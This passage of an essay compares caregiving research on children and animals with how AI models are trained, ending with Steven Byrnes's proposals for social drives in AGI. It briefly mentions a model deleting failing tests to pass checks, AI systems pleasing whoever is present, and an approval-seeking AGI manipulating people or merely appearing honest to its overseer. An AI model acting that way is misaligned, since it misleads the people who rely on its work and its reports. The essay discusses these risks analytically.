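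Keller (2018), in *Universality claim of attachment theory*, argues that attachment researchers have mistaken Western middle-class ways for human nature. She distinguishes two strategies of child care, one in which the baby takes the lead and adults respond to its wishes, and another in which caregivers, who may be children themselves, are experts who know what a baby needs without asking what it wants. Attachment is an emotional bond negotiated between baby and adult under the first strategy, but can be a network of responsibilities under the second. Morelli, Chaudhary and colleagues (2017), in *Taking Culture Seriously*, also argue that local conditions determine what attachments children form, and they want researchers to start with ethnography.

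If Keller is right, a psychologist who rates a Nso mother as insensitive may be marking her down for raising the kind of child the Nso value.

Mesman and colleagues reply that critics have confused sensitivity with the Western ways of showing it. Ainsworth developed the idea partly from fieldwork in Uganda, and her definition doesn't require a mother to chat, smile or play face to face. A mother can respond to her baby's signals just as sensitively by breastfeeding or patting the baby. Mesman and colleagues know of no study of ordinary infant care in which adults ignored distress. Even the Gusii of Kenya, whom critics cite because mothers barely look at or talk to their babies, respond when a baby cries. As for multiple caregivers, Ainsworth had already written that a baby can have several attachment figures.

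Mesman and colleagues also cite a study in which mothers from 26 cultural groups ranked behaviours to describe the ideal mother. Their descriptions closely matched the experts' picture of a sensitive mother. This is weaker support than it appears, because people may not act on their ideals, and researchers chose the behaviours to be ranked.

Keller and others replied in *The myth of universal sensitive responsiveness* (2018). They object to defining sensitivity as meeting an infant's needs, because cultures differ on what infants need and what good care is. Mesman and colleagues face a difficulty under either a broad or a narrow definition. If sensitivity includes any care that meets a baby's needs, it will be found wherever babies survive, so finding it everywhere proves little. If it means following the baby's lead, the Nso and Gusii descriptions are evidence that it isn't universal.

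The field observations settle part of the dispute. Mothers don't raise infants alone in any of the forager societies Konner reviews, so a theory that made exclusive mothering the human norm would be wrong. Bowlby's followers can fairly say that he never called it necessary, but for decades most of them studied only mothers. The critics can't use foragers to show that infants do equally well without a main caregiver, because forager infants nearly always have one. Comforting a crying baby promptly is also common across societies that otherwise have little in common, which makes it a good candidate for something all infants need.

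Counting who holds a baby can't show whether the rest of sensitivity affects how children fare everywhere. Researchers would have to measure how several caregivers treat each child in a society like that of the Nso, and then see whether the differences predict anything that both attachment researchers and Nso parents value.

### Living foragers and the human past

Humans lived as hunter-gatherers for more than 95 per cent of their history, and some anthropologists think shared care helped to shape the species. But a BaYaka camp does not necessarily show how infants are meant to live. Chaudhary and colleagues warn against treating foragers as "living fossils", since they have had as many millennia of biological and cultural change as anyone else. When researchers observed them, the Efe got most of their calories from crops, some Agta worked for wages, and the !Xun had settled down and grew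 millet.

Foragers also differ in how they care for children. Baka women sometimes breastfeed other women's babies, which !Xun custom forbids. Hadza parents shout at their children and sometimes hit them, while among the Aka hitting an infant is said to be grounds for divorce. None of these peoples can represent all foragers today, let alone those of 50,000 years ago.

Features that many of them share, such as constant company and quick comfort, are better clues to the past. But Chaudhary notes that much of human psychology evolved to be flexible, so children may do well under arrangements their ancestors never knew. Natural selection also favours whatever leaves more surviving descendants, which may not make a child happy or kind.

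## What does shared care do to the young of other species?

Shared care might make a species more cooperative over many generations, or it might make an individual more sociable within its lifetime. People often confuse these claims, but each needs its own evidence. Biologists test the claim about evolution by comparing species, and the claim about individuals by raising animals of one species in different ways. A marmoset could be generous because its ancestors raised their young together, regardless of how it grew up itself. A mouse could become more sociable in a crowded nest even if shared care had never affected how its species evolved.

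### Marmosets and meerkats

In cooperative breeding, animals other than the parents (alloparents) regularly help raise a group's young. According to *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (2025), about 15 to 25 per cent of bird species breed this way, but only 2.5 to 3 per cent of mammals do. Among mammals, only mothers produce milk, so helpers have less to do.

Common marmosets, small monkeys from Brazil, usually have twins, and for the first months somebody carries them almost all the time. Carrying slows an animal down, so the mother, father and older siblings share the work. They also share food. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* (2020) describes how a marmoset holds a piece of food, calls, and waits for a youngster to come and take it. In sharing tests in captivity, group members may share up to 80 per cent of the food they obtain.

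Meerkats, a kind of African mongoose, live in groups where one dominant female has most of the pups and the other members help guard and feed them. Meerkats eat scorpions, which are hard to catch and can sting. In 2006 Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe reported that helpers bring young pups dead or disabled scorpions and give older pups live ones. The helpers seem to choose based on the pups' begging calls. When the researchers played recordings of older pups' calls to groups with young pups, helpers brought more live prey. Helpers can therefore give pups suitable prey without knowing what the pups know.

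### Winning over a caregiver

The American anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argues that shared care changed human infants as well as their caregivers. An infant chimpanzee is in almost constant contact with its mother and can largely take her care for granted. Once our ancestors began to share child care, their infants lost this security, because a mother with little help might give up on a baby, and a grandmother or cousin could choose which child to feed. A baby did better if it could tell who was willing to help, hold that person's attention and make itself appealing. Many children died young, so even a small advantage could matter. Over many generations, natural selection would have favoured babies who took an interest in what other people felt and intended. The pressure on babies to appeal to potential helpers has a parallel in AI systems that learn to please whoever is present.

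Hrdy thinks that growing up among several caregivers first brought out social skills that apes already had in a simple form, and that selection then favoured the infants who developed those skills most readily.

Marmosets behave in some of the ways Hrdy describes. In *Anxious about rejection, avoidant of neglect*, Yano-Nashimoto, Truzzi and colleagues (2024) observed that carriers tired of an infant would push it, bite it or roll on the floor to get it off. The infant called loudly, which seemed to bring other family members, and it usually climbed straight from one carrier to the next. But calling for help requires much less understanding than working out what someone intends, and shared care has not made marmosets, which have small brains, especially good at that. Hrdy can reply that they never had an ape's intelligence to build on. That is reasonable, but it makes her argument hard to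 test, because humans are the only apes that breed cooperatively.

### A test of giving in 15 species

It is easier to test whether cooperative breeders are more inclined to help. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2017) explains Hrdy's view that helpers need a motive to help, even if that motive evolved because the young are their relatives or because others punish animals that do nothing.

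*The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (Burkart, Allon and colleagues, 2014) measured unprompted giving in 24 groups from 15 primate species, including three groups of kindergarten children. The researchers fixed a sliding board outside the cage, with a handle at one end and a bowl of food at the other. An animal could pull the handle to bring the food within reach of the cage, but the bowl was more than two arms' lengths from the handle, and the board slid back as soon as the animal let go. The animal at the handle could therefore feed others but not itself.

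Each animal first learned to use the board with the food close to the handle. The group then had five sessions of 70 trials with food in the distant bowl, alternating with five sessions in which the bowl was empty. A group's score was the percentage of trials, over the last two sessions, in which one member provided food for another. The score included only animals that pulled significantly more often when there was food. If a group kept giving, the researchers blocked access to the bowl to see whether the animals would stop pulling when nobody could get the food.

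The researchers then compared several explanations for the differences between species. They used a regression that accounts for similarity among closely related species, and scored each model with AICc, which measures how well a model fits the data and adds a penalty for complexity. The table shows how much worse each explanation scored than the best one.

| Explanation for giving | AICc gap without humans | AICc gap with humans |
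|---|---|---|
| Care from anyone other than the mother | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting bonds between mates | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Tolerance of others at food | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Strong bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Hunting together | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Strong bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |

When two models' scores differ by Δ, the better model is favoured by a factor of e^(Δ/2). The model based on care from others beats the one based on bonds between mates by 16, so it is better supported by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. The children gave about as much as the pattern in other primates predicts for a species with so much shared care. Burkart and colleagues conclude that our ancestors became unusually helpful when they began to raise children together.

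### What the critics say

The odds of 3,000 to one depend on each group being typical of its species, and *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2021) points out that 11 of the 15 species were represented by a single group. Chimpanzee groups, at least, can differ in how much they give. In *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2021) gave three groups at a Zambian sanctuary a button that released fruit juice from a fountain five metres away. The 29 regular users pushed the button more often when others could drink the juice than when no one could reach it. But one group gave significantly more often than the other two, so a researcher who tested only one group might have got the species wrong. The chimpanzees' motives were also mixed, since after about a third of the pushes, the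 one that had pushed the button went towards the fountain.

Japanese macaques are a more serious problem for the theory. They have a strict hierarchy and don't breed cooperatively, and the group that Burkart and colleagues tested scored zero. Bhattacharjee, Cousin and colleagues (2023), in *Prosociality in a despotic society*, gave much the same test to a group of over 170 macaques in a large enclosure. Of the 25 that took part, nine qualified as givers, and those nine provided food in 68.8 per cent of trials.

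Group size may explain some of the difference. Suppose each animal has a 5 per cent chance of helping in each trial. In a group of five, at least one animal will help in 23 per cent of trials (1 − 0.95⁵), but in a group of 25 the figure is 72 per cent. A few generous animals can also give a large group a high score. Group size doesn't explain the marmosets' generosity, though, because they lived in groups of only four to seven.

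The sample also contained few cooperative breeders. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* (2016) notes that, apart from humans, they all belonged to one family, the marmosets and tamarins. Shared ancestry could therefore explain their similarity. In *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020) adapted the test for eight species of the crow family, which is only distantly related to primates. Of the two cooperative breeders, azure-winged magpies provided food in 98 per cent of trials in one group and 64 per cent in another, and carrion crows did so in 57 per cent. But New Caledonian crows, which aren't known to breed cooperatively, scored 70 per cent in one group and zero in another. The link with cooperative breeding appeared mainly in females,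 and leaving the jackdaws out of the analysis made the overall result unreliable.

*Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* (Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2016) raises a different objection, that the board measures something marmosets and tamarins rarely do in ordinary life. In the wild, these animals give food almost entirely to the young, usually after the young beg, and often resist giving it. When food passes between adults, the dominant female has usually stolen it. Thornton and colleagues also object to counting fathers as helpers, since fathers care for the young in many species that don't breed cooperatively.

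They also don't accept that sharing care makes a species cleverer. Banded mongooses raise their young together, as meerkats do, but there is no evidence that they teach their pups. The pups have little need of lessons because their prey is slow and easy to catch. Helpers may free up a mother's energy, but she could use it to have more offspring rather than ones with bigger brains. Marmosets and tamarins do have more young than any other primates.

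Helpers within one species differ too. In *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, Burkart (2015) found that marmoset groups with more female helpers gave less. Male helpers gave more if they were older or had experience rearing infants.

Shared care and unprompted giving probably go together in primates, but the evidence comes from a few lineages and an artificial task. It also tells us more about helpers than about infants, so it leaves the most distinctive part of Hrdy's argument untested. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* considers a rival account in which human babies first became more helpless and people then began to share their care. This account fits the pattern in birds, where cooperative breeding is more common in species with helpless chicks. The paper favours the opposite order for humans, with shared care coming first.

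### Mice with more than one mother

The neuroscientist Igor Branchi and his colleagues had several mouse mothers, usually three, raise their litters in one nest and nurse one another's pups until weaning. In 2006 the team reported that mice from these communal nests sought more social contact as adults than those raised by a single mother, and that the males settled more quickly into dominant or subordinate roles.

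The effect lasted into adulthood, but having more mothers may not have caused it, because the pups also received more care and had far more company of their own age. *Early Social Enrichment Improves Social Motivation and Skills* (2016) describes a simpler version, in which one extra female stays with a mother and her pups until weaning. This also had lasting benefits whether or not the extra female had milk. Milk alone does not explain them, but she still added warmth, touch and company.

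In *Outcomes of early social experiences on glucocorticoid and endocannabinoid systems* (2023), 12 rat mothers who shared nests in groups of three spent less time on maternal behaviour than 10 who nested alone. Their pups may still have had a mother with them more of the time than the lone mothers' pups did. Suppose a lone mother is in the nest 60 per cent of the time, while three mothers who share a nest are each there 50 per cent of the time. If the three come and go independently, at least one is present 87.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5³), though a mother there by herself has three litters to look after.

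Shared care may make young animals more competitive as well as more sociable. *Communal breeding affects offspring behaviours associated with a competitive social environment* (2018) reports tests on 41 adult male house mice descended from wild ones. Those from communal nests explored more and were more competitive towards unrelated males. Growing up in a crowded nest may prepare a mouse to compete in a crowded environment.

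### Voles with one parent or two

Prairie voles are North American rodents that form lasting pairs, and fathers help to raise the pups. To study what a second parent adds, researchers remove the father. *Dynamic duos* (2025) reports that voles raised by single mothers take longer to form a preference for a mate and are less inclined to care for pups that aren't their own. Being raised by two parents seems to make a vole a better helper, which is close to the effect that Hrdy's account depends on.

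But the second parent also brings more care. *The Role of Early Life Experience and Species Differences in Alcohol Intake* (2012) explains that vole parents coordinate their trips to leave the pups alone as little as possible. Single mothers leave pups alone more often, and those pups get less licking and grooming overall. Even so, voles raised by one parent drank no more alcohol than those raised by two, contrary to what the researchers had expected. *Paternal Deprivation Alters Neural Stem Cells Proliferation and Epigenetic Histone Modifications* (2026) found changes in regions of the adult brain that produce new cells, but no difference in males' sexual behaviour.

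### How marmosets learn to call, and whom they trust

Over its first months, an infant marmoset's noisy calls give way to clear adult ones. *Early development of turn-taking with parents shapes vocal acoustics* (Takahashi, Fenley and Ghazanfar, 2016) found that infants produced more mature calls when a parent answered them promptly. In 2017 the same laboratory tested this in twins by answering their calls with recordings of a parent, one twin more often than the other, for the first two months. The twin that got more replies developed adult calls sooner. Twins share a womb and a family, so this is good evidence that a caregiver's responsiveness can speed up vocal development.

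Gultekin and Hage (2017), in *Limiting parental feedback disrupts vocal development in marmoset monkeys*, studied older marmosets, which were separated from their parents after the third month and still made infant calls when they were nearly adult. Separation removes much more than vocal replies, so this experiment identifies the cause less precisely. Marmosets also don't learn everything from their elders. *Vocal taking turns is premature at birth* (2025) found that newborns already take turns in a rough way and improve with the sounds they hear.

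Yano-Nashimoto and colleagues studied how infants respond to different caregivers. They put an infant in one cage and its mother, father or older sibling in the next, then opened a shutter between them. They observed 25 infants in 55 infant-caregiver pairs across 286 sessions. The twins Saku and Gaku had a tolerant mother, who picked them up quickly and kept carrying them, and a father who repeatedly pushed them off. They clung quietly to their mother, but avoided their father and often kept calling while he carried them. In general, infants avoided caregivers who were slow to fetch them or who rejected them. One infant's behaviour varied more between two caregivers than two infants' behaviour did towards the same caregiver. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.048), but it resembles the finding that a human baby can be secure with its father and insecure with its mother.

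The team also compared six family-reared infants with five that staff raised by hand because their mothers couldn't feed them. Most of the hand-reared infants spent at least three hours with their families on several days a week. Their relatives treated them much like the family-reared infants, but they avoided their relatives more and kept making distress calls at an age when the others had largely stopped. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, so early illness or hunger could have contributed to these differences. The observations covered only early life, so they can't show whether the differences lasted.

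### Monkeys raised by peers and staff

Rhesus monkeys normally depend on their mothers, but for decades American laboratories raised some without them. *Infant rhesus macaque (Macaca mulatta) personality and subjective well-being* describes the routine for 55 infants born between 2013 and 2016. Staff took each infant from its mother on the day of birth and kept it alone for about the first five weeks, where it could see and hear others. Staff were present 13 hours a day and came every two hours to feed and clean. The infants then joined small groups of the same age.

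Being raised in a nursery by changing staff is more like living in a residential home with shift staff than growing up in a marmoset family. But all the nursery infants had the same routine, so comparing them with each other can't isolate the effect of changing staff. Comparing them with monkeys raised by their mothers can't either, because nursery infants also lack a mother, milk on demand and most physical contact.

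Raising monkeys with peers instead of mothers has large effects. In studies covered by *Biological Contribution to Social Influences on Alcohol Drinking*, monkeys raised in groups of four without adults became attached to one another, but they were more fearful and explored less than mother-reared monkeys. At 50 months, they also drank more alcohol when both groups had access to it for an hour a day. When the researchers isolated the animals, the mother-reared monkeys began to drink just as much. Like kibbutz children, the peer-reared monkeys had steady companions, but they had no parents to go to in the afternoon.

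*Abnormality of anxious behaviors and functional connectivity* (2023) also found unusual anxious behaviour in 14 peer-reared monkeys aged two to four, compared with 11 raised by their mothers. According to *Nursery- vs. Mother-Reared Baboons* (2024), abnormal behaviour persists into adulthood in nursery-reared rhesus monkeys but declines or disappears with age in pigtail macaques. If two such closely related species differ this much, we can't use either to predict how long the effects would last in children.

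*Neonatal face-to-face interactions promote later social behaviour in infant rhesus monkeys* (Dettmer, Kaburu and colleagues, 2016) reports a more useful comparison, an experiment with human caregivers. The researchers randomly assigned some nursery infants to extra face-to-face sessions, in which a person looked into the infant's eyes and smacked their lips as a monkey mother does. Other infants got extra handling without this. At two months, the face-to-face group showed more interest in others. Both groups had extra attention, so what the caregivers did mattered, not just how long they spent with an infant.

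### Chimpanzees with more responsive nurses

The Yerkes primate centre in Georgia ran two kinds of nursery for infant chimpanzees whose mothers couldn't look after them. *Emotional engagements predict and enhance social cognition in young chimpanzees* compared 32 infants in standard care with 17 in responsive care. In standard care, one person looked after about 13 infants, and each infant had an hour of contact a day. In responsive care, one person looked after one or two infants and spent five hours with them each weekday, communicating in ways natural to chimpanzees.

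*Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that the infants in responsive care developed better social understanding. Attachment improved too. *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* describes a study of 46 infants that found more disorganised attachment among those who had only peers for company than among those who also had a human substitute mother. But infants in responsive care had five times as much contact each weekday, as well as a different kind of contact. The results therefore show that better nursing helps, but not whether time, sensitivity or familiarity helped most.

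The effects of very poor rearing can last into adulthood. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* cites a study of adult chimpanzees that had spent their first two years in impoverished conditions. These chimpanzees were worse than mother-reared ones at adjusting when the rules of a task changed, even though both groups had lived at the same facility for the previous six years.

*Evidence of organized but not disorganized attachment in wild Western chimpanzee offspring* (2025) suggests that disorganised attachment is not a normal part of chimpanzee development. Young wild chimpanzees differed in how they were attached to their mothers, but the researchers found no disorganised attachment. Captivity and the loss of a mother may produce it, or wild infants who develop it may die before anyone observes them.

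### What carries over to children

The best-supported lesson from these animals is that responsive care helps the young develop. Prompt replies helped marmosets develop adult calls, and face-to-face attention made young rhesus monkeys more interested in others. In both experiments, the animals differed in how others responded to them, not in how many caregivers they had. The results agree with the St. Petersburg finding that children benefit when caregivers learn to respond to them. The marmoset families also suggest that an infant can keep track of several caregivers and treat each according to its experience with them, provided it meets the same ones repeatedly.

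We can learn much less from these species about caregiver turnover, because their caregivers tend to stay. Marmoset helpers are mostly parents and older siblings, who remain in the group while the infant grows up. Vole fathers return to the same nest, and mothers in a communal mouse nest stay together until weaning. In this respect, the young of these species are much more like infants in a forager camp than children cared for by shift staff.

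The closest thing to an experiment on caregiver turnover was done in mice. Francesca D'Amato, Marco Battaglia and colleagues (2011) left pups with their own mother for a day and then moved them to a new adoptive mother on each of the next four days. These pups called more when left alone. They also breathed more heavily than other mice in air rich in carbon dioxide, a reaction linked to panic disorder in people, and still did so as adults. Every pup had a mother throughout, so changing mothers can have lasting effects even when care is always available. But the moves also involved handling, strange smells and new nestmates, and the experiment measured anxiety rather than cooperation.

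Mice may also be poor models for what a child loses when caregivers change. Yano-Nashimoto and colleagues point out that rat and mouse pups attach to particular individuals less selectively than primates do, perhaps because mothers often nurse one another's young. A pup that accepts almost any mother has less to lose when one replaces another. An infant marmoset clings to its parents at once but not to a stranger, so it would be a better subject for such an experiment, though the experiment would be harder to justify.

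## Who would be the caregivers of an AGI?

Marmoset infants and human babies are born ready to seek out particular caregivers. A machine would do so only if someone designed it to or its training happened to make it do so. Who would raise an AGI, and whether it would matter, therefore depends on what kind of machine it is. The leading AI systems of 2026 learn mostly from text and scores. A machine that had drives like a baby's and kept learning from the people around it would be very different, and nobody has built one.

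### Turing's child machine

In 1950, when Turing proposed educating a machine, he pictured one teacher. He thought an adult's mind came from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. A programmer would write a simple program to serve as the newborn mind, try to teach it, and write another if it learned badly. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He had already taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

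*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) wrongly says that education meant only rewards and punishments to Turing, who thought these could be at best a part of teaching. He argued that a pupil who gets nothing else can receive no more information than the rewards and punishments carry, so the teacher also needs a language in which to give instructions. He didn't ask whether a machine would learn differently from several teachers, or from teachers who kept leaving.

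### How companies train a leading model

Today's leading AI systems are built around large language models, programs that produce text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Companies disclose less about training than they used to, so some of what follows is based on methods they published several years ago. Companies also repeat and mix the training steps.

*Pretraining* comes first. The model predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code, and the training program adjusts the weights, one batch of texts at a time, to make the real continuation more likely. In the simplest version, the new weights are w − η(1/B)Σgᵢ, where w is the old weights, B is the number of texts in the batch, gᵢ is the direction of weight change that would increase the error on text i, and η is the step size. A Victorian sermon, a quarrel on a forum and a programming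 manual may all be in one batch, and the model gets a single averaged correction from them. The collection has millions of writers, many of them dead, and most had no idea they were teaching anything.

Next, the model learns to imitate good answers from paid writers, specialists or other models. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write such answers and to judge the model's answers.

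Those judgements are *preference feedback*. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. OpenAI then trained a second program, a reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If 70 out of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether every rater leaned slightly towards A or 70 loved A and 30 hated it. The score also doesn't record who the raters were. In the last stage, the main model produced new answers, and OpenAI trained it to make high-scoring ones more likely.

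Turing's point that rewards convey little information also applies to raters' rankings. Ranking nine answers conveys at most log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings for about 33,000 requests, which together conveyed at most 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes, about the size of a 13,000-word story. The model OpenAI started from had learned from hundreds of gigabytes of text. Raters can still change a model's behaviour a great deal because they mostly select among things it has already learned from writers.

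AI graders have since taken over much of the judging. In 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a method in which a model compares answers against written principles. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Claude now writes practice conversations and suitable responses, and ranks possible responses, all of which can help train later versions. Older models therefore help teach new ones, rather as older children help look after a BaYaka baby.

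*Reinforcement learning* also covers tasks whose results a program can check, such as fixing software bugs. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers build the tasks and the checks. Anthropic's *Alignment*, a page about one of its research teams, says its researchers develop methods, environments and datasets for training Claude. If a check is badly written, it may reward a model for deleting a test that its code fails just as readily as for fixing the code.

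A company can also write down the character it wants its model to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and is written mainly for Claude itself. It explains the reasons for most of its guidance, because Anthropic expects values that a model understands and endorses to hold up better than values imposed on it. The acknowledgements name more than 40 people at Anthropic and 16 outside commenters, including a bishop. Several Claude models commented on drafts and wrote some first-draft text. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it has revised repeatedly since 2024.

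Finally, the *public* uses the model. An ordinary conversation doesn't change the weights, so what a user teaches the model doesn't carry over to the next conversation unless the product saves notes or the user pastes the old conversation in. But companies may train later models on users' ratings and, depending on users' settings, their conversations.

The table shows how much each group of teachers changes and what the group knows about earlier lessons. Companies publish almost nothing about staff or rater turnover, so the third column is partly inference.

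| Step | Who supplies the lessons | How often they change | What they know of earlier lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Millions of writers; developers choose the texts | A new mixture for each new model | Writers: nothing. Developers: which texts they chose |
| Examples | Paid writers, specialists, other models | Probably from project to project | Mostly the instructions for the job |
| Preference feedback | Paid raters and AI graders | Raters by project, graders with each new version | The answers in front of them |
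| Reinforcement learning | Developers, through tasks and automatic checks | Tasks change often | Developers: test results. Checks: nothing |
| Written character | A few main authors and many commenters | Slowly; the document changes between versions | More than most, from tests and earlier models |
| Public use | Hundreds of millions of users | With almost every conversation | What they have seen for themselves |

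### The five features applied to a language model

Far more people are involved in raising an AGI than in any arrangement in the research on children, but their number means little because most of them contribute only a tiny part of one average.

*Turnover* is harder to judge. A child in a baby home loses one caregiver after another. Pretraining usually shuffles the texts, so a model learns from writers of different centuries together instead of losing them one by one. The later stages of training do come in sequence, and each can weaken what an earlier one taught. Among the people who lead the work, there may be less turnover than among caregivers in many orphanages. According to Askell and colleagues' acknowledgements, Amanda Askell helped create the Claude Character project in 2023, and she was still leading that work in January 2026. Anthropic released several generations of Claude in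 that time. Companies often begin a new model with a fresh pretraining run, so in this case one caregiver stayed through a succession of children.

*Consistency* is about as low as it could be once the model is in use. Nearly every conversation is with somebody new, and without saved notes the model can't recognise a user who comes back every day, whereas even the children in Tizard's nurseries could recognise a nurse who came back from her holiday. Askell and colleagues tell Claude that it can lack lasting memory and can run as many instances at once.

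*Sensitivity* is harder to apply. An automatic check responds to every attempt immediately, which no parent does, but Ainsworth meant an adult who understands what a baby needs, and nobody has established that a language model needs anything. Anthropic treats whether models have needs as an open question. It has let some models end conversations with abusive users, and has promised to interview models about their preferences when it retires them.

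A company can coordinate caregivers better than a shift-staffed home can. Askell and colleagues give their document final authority over all other guidance for Claude, and aim for every part of the training to agree with it. A rater in one country and an engineer in another can then work towards the same character without meeting. The kibbutz similarly had many teachers who shared one ideology. But people who share a document may still judge differently. Users have no common instructions, and even OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors, who had common instructions and careful screening, agreed with each other on which answer was better only about 73 per cent of the time.

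Coordination among caregivers may also matter more for a model than for a child. Harris argued that what children learn at home mostly doesn't carry over to other settings, but Askell and colleagues think that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. For example, they say that if developers taught Claude always to recommend professional help when people discuss their feelings, it might come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping. If Askell and colleagues are right, one team's clumsy rule could affect the model's behaviour in every setting.

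Askell and colleagues compare their position to that of parents, but they write that Anthropic has much more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and that it has a commercial incentive that could affect which traits it encourages.

The boy in the residential home is therefore a fair comparison for consistency but a poor one for coordination. A more basic difference is that he is disposed to form attachments and suffers because he has nobody suitable to attach himself to. No training step deliberately gives a language model that disposition, though the model may imitate the attachments described in human writing.

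### A machine with social drives

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes works on a hypothetical machine that might have such a disposition. His "brain-like AGI" would learn in a similar way to the human cortex and keep learning for as long as it ran.

In Byrnes's account of the brain, the cortex and related areas learn nearly everything from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives. These drives make some things rewarding from the start, such as eating when hungry. In a machine, programmers would have to write these drives as a *reward function*, which calculates how good or bad each moment is for the learner. By his formula, suitable social drives plus suitable life experience produce an AGI with kind goals.

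He introduces the drives because he thinks upbringing isn't enough on its own. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in affectionate human families, and this has sometimes led to terrible injuries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety writer, had already argued in 2008 that children who respond to kind parents by becoming kind do so because evolution built that response. By the same argument, a machine built only to make paperclips would keep that goal even if loving parents raised it.

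This seems right, and it fits the animal research. Even closely related species of monkey differ in how long the effects of nursery rearing last, so we can't assume that a machine would respond to its upbringing as a child does. But the argument shows only that the right drives are necessary, not how much upbringing matters once a machine has them.

Byrnes has moved some way towards the view that an AGI's childhood matters little, and as a first approximation he would mostly ignore it. In January 2026 he added a warning that programmers control an AGI's childhood but not the world it enters afterwards. He points out that parents often shape how a child behaves at home, only for the grown child to move to a distant city and find that other habits work better there. Similarly, an AGI that never stops learning should settle into whatever habits suit its drives and surroundings.

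He then qualifies this, noting that people from different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life and that early experience clearly mattered for children in Romanian orphanages. An AGI might also take an irreversible step, or rewrite its own code, before later experience corrected what it had learned early. The kibbutz adolescents who moved home before the age of six support his first approximation, since they later resembled those who had always slept at home. But they moved to better care, whereas an AGI's care might get worse if it goes from careful teachers to careless users.

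Byrnes also doubts that raising an AGI in a family would be practical. An AGI that could think a thousand times faster than a person could get through 20 years of experience in about a week. But if its upbringing also required 5,000 hours of conversation with people at human speed, those hours would take 208 days, and competitors who skipped them would be far ahead. He therefore suggests that an AGI might learn mostly by watching people, perhaps in sped-up videos with labels showing whom to admire.

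He comes closest to discussing the number of caregivers in a remark about saving time. Ten copies of the AGI could each talk to a different person for an hour, and programmers could then merge what the copies had learned. He thinks this might teach nearly as much as ten conversations in a row, particularly if they covered different subjects. No child has been raised this way. An Aka baby also has several caregivers at once, but it is one baby, and it can see how they treat each other. After a merger, the AGI would "remember" ten people who each had its full attention at the same time. We can't tell from research on children whether it would form ten relationships, one blurred relationship or none.

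### Whose approval should it want?

In 2025 Byrnes described two human drives in more detail. "Sympathy reward" makes us feel good when others feel good and bad when they suffer. "Approval reward" makes us feel good when others think well of us, and he believes it also leads to pride, including pride in behaving well when nobody is watching.

In 2026 Byrnes considered what sympathy and approval would each do in a very powerful machine. Sympathy alone might lead it to put everyone on a drip of pleasant drugs, whether they wanted it or not. Approval could restrain the machine by making it proud of respecting people's wishes, but it might instead lead the machine to manipulate people into adoring it. Byrnes wavered on whether the good effects of approval would survive once the machine had nothing to fear from being caught. He concluded that they could, but only with the right design.

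A caregiver who rewards honesty could easily teach an AGI only to appear honest. Suppose programmers make an AGI care about the approval of one admirable man, whom Byrnes calls Hugh. Hugh approves of honesty, but his praise depends on whether the machine appears honest to him, and appearing honest is probably easier to learn than being honest. Byrnes would therefore rather start from something the machine enjoys for its own sake, such as clearing up its own confusion, and hope that this grows into pride in being truthful with others.

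The problem arises even though Hugh is a continuous caregiver. Several Hughs might help, since a trick that fools one may not fool another, or they might teach the machine to behave differently with each of them. Byrnes doesn't explore this. He acknowledges that his plan might fail in many ways, and he expects the arrival of such machines to go badly. Nobody can test the plan yet, partly because the neuroscience of the drives is unfinished.

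### The case for caregivers

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik is more hopeful about what caregivers could teach a machine. In her 2023 column *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she argues that people have always faced a version of the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI's goals agree with ours. Every generation has to raise intelligent, independent children who share its values but can also change or reject them. Caregivers do this by passing on what they know while giving children a safe place to experiment. Gopnik thinks that if AI systems ever become truly autonomous, we will have to care for them and help them form their own goals.

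Gopnik says that children have always had many caregivers, including grandparents, older siblings and unrelated helpers, and that care often grows out of particular relationships. A forager child has both many caregivers and particular relationships with them, but an AI with a million users might have only the many caregivers. Gopnik doesn't discuss how many caregivers a machine would need or how long they should stay, and she doesn't address Byrnes's objection that human parents start with human children. She describes persuasively what good caregivers do but leaves open whether a machine would respond to such care.

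The writer Brian Christian (2025) argues that caregiving and AI were linked from the beginning. Yet AI researchers have seldom seen themselves as caregivers. Croeser and Eckersley (2019), in *Theories of Parenting and Their Application to Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of Kismet, a robot with infant-like responses. Its designers wrote about "the caregiver" without ever putting themselves in that role.

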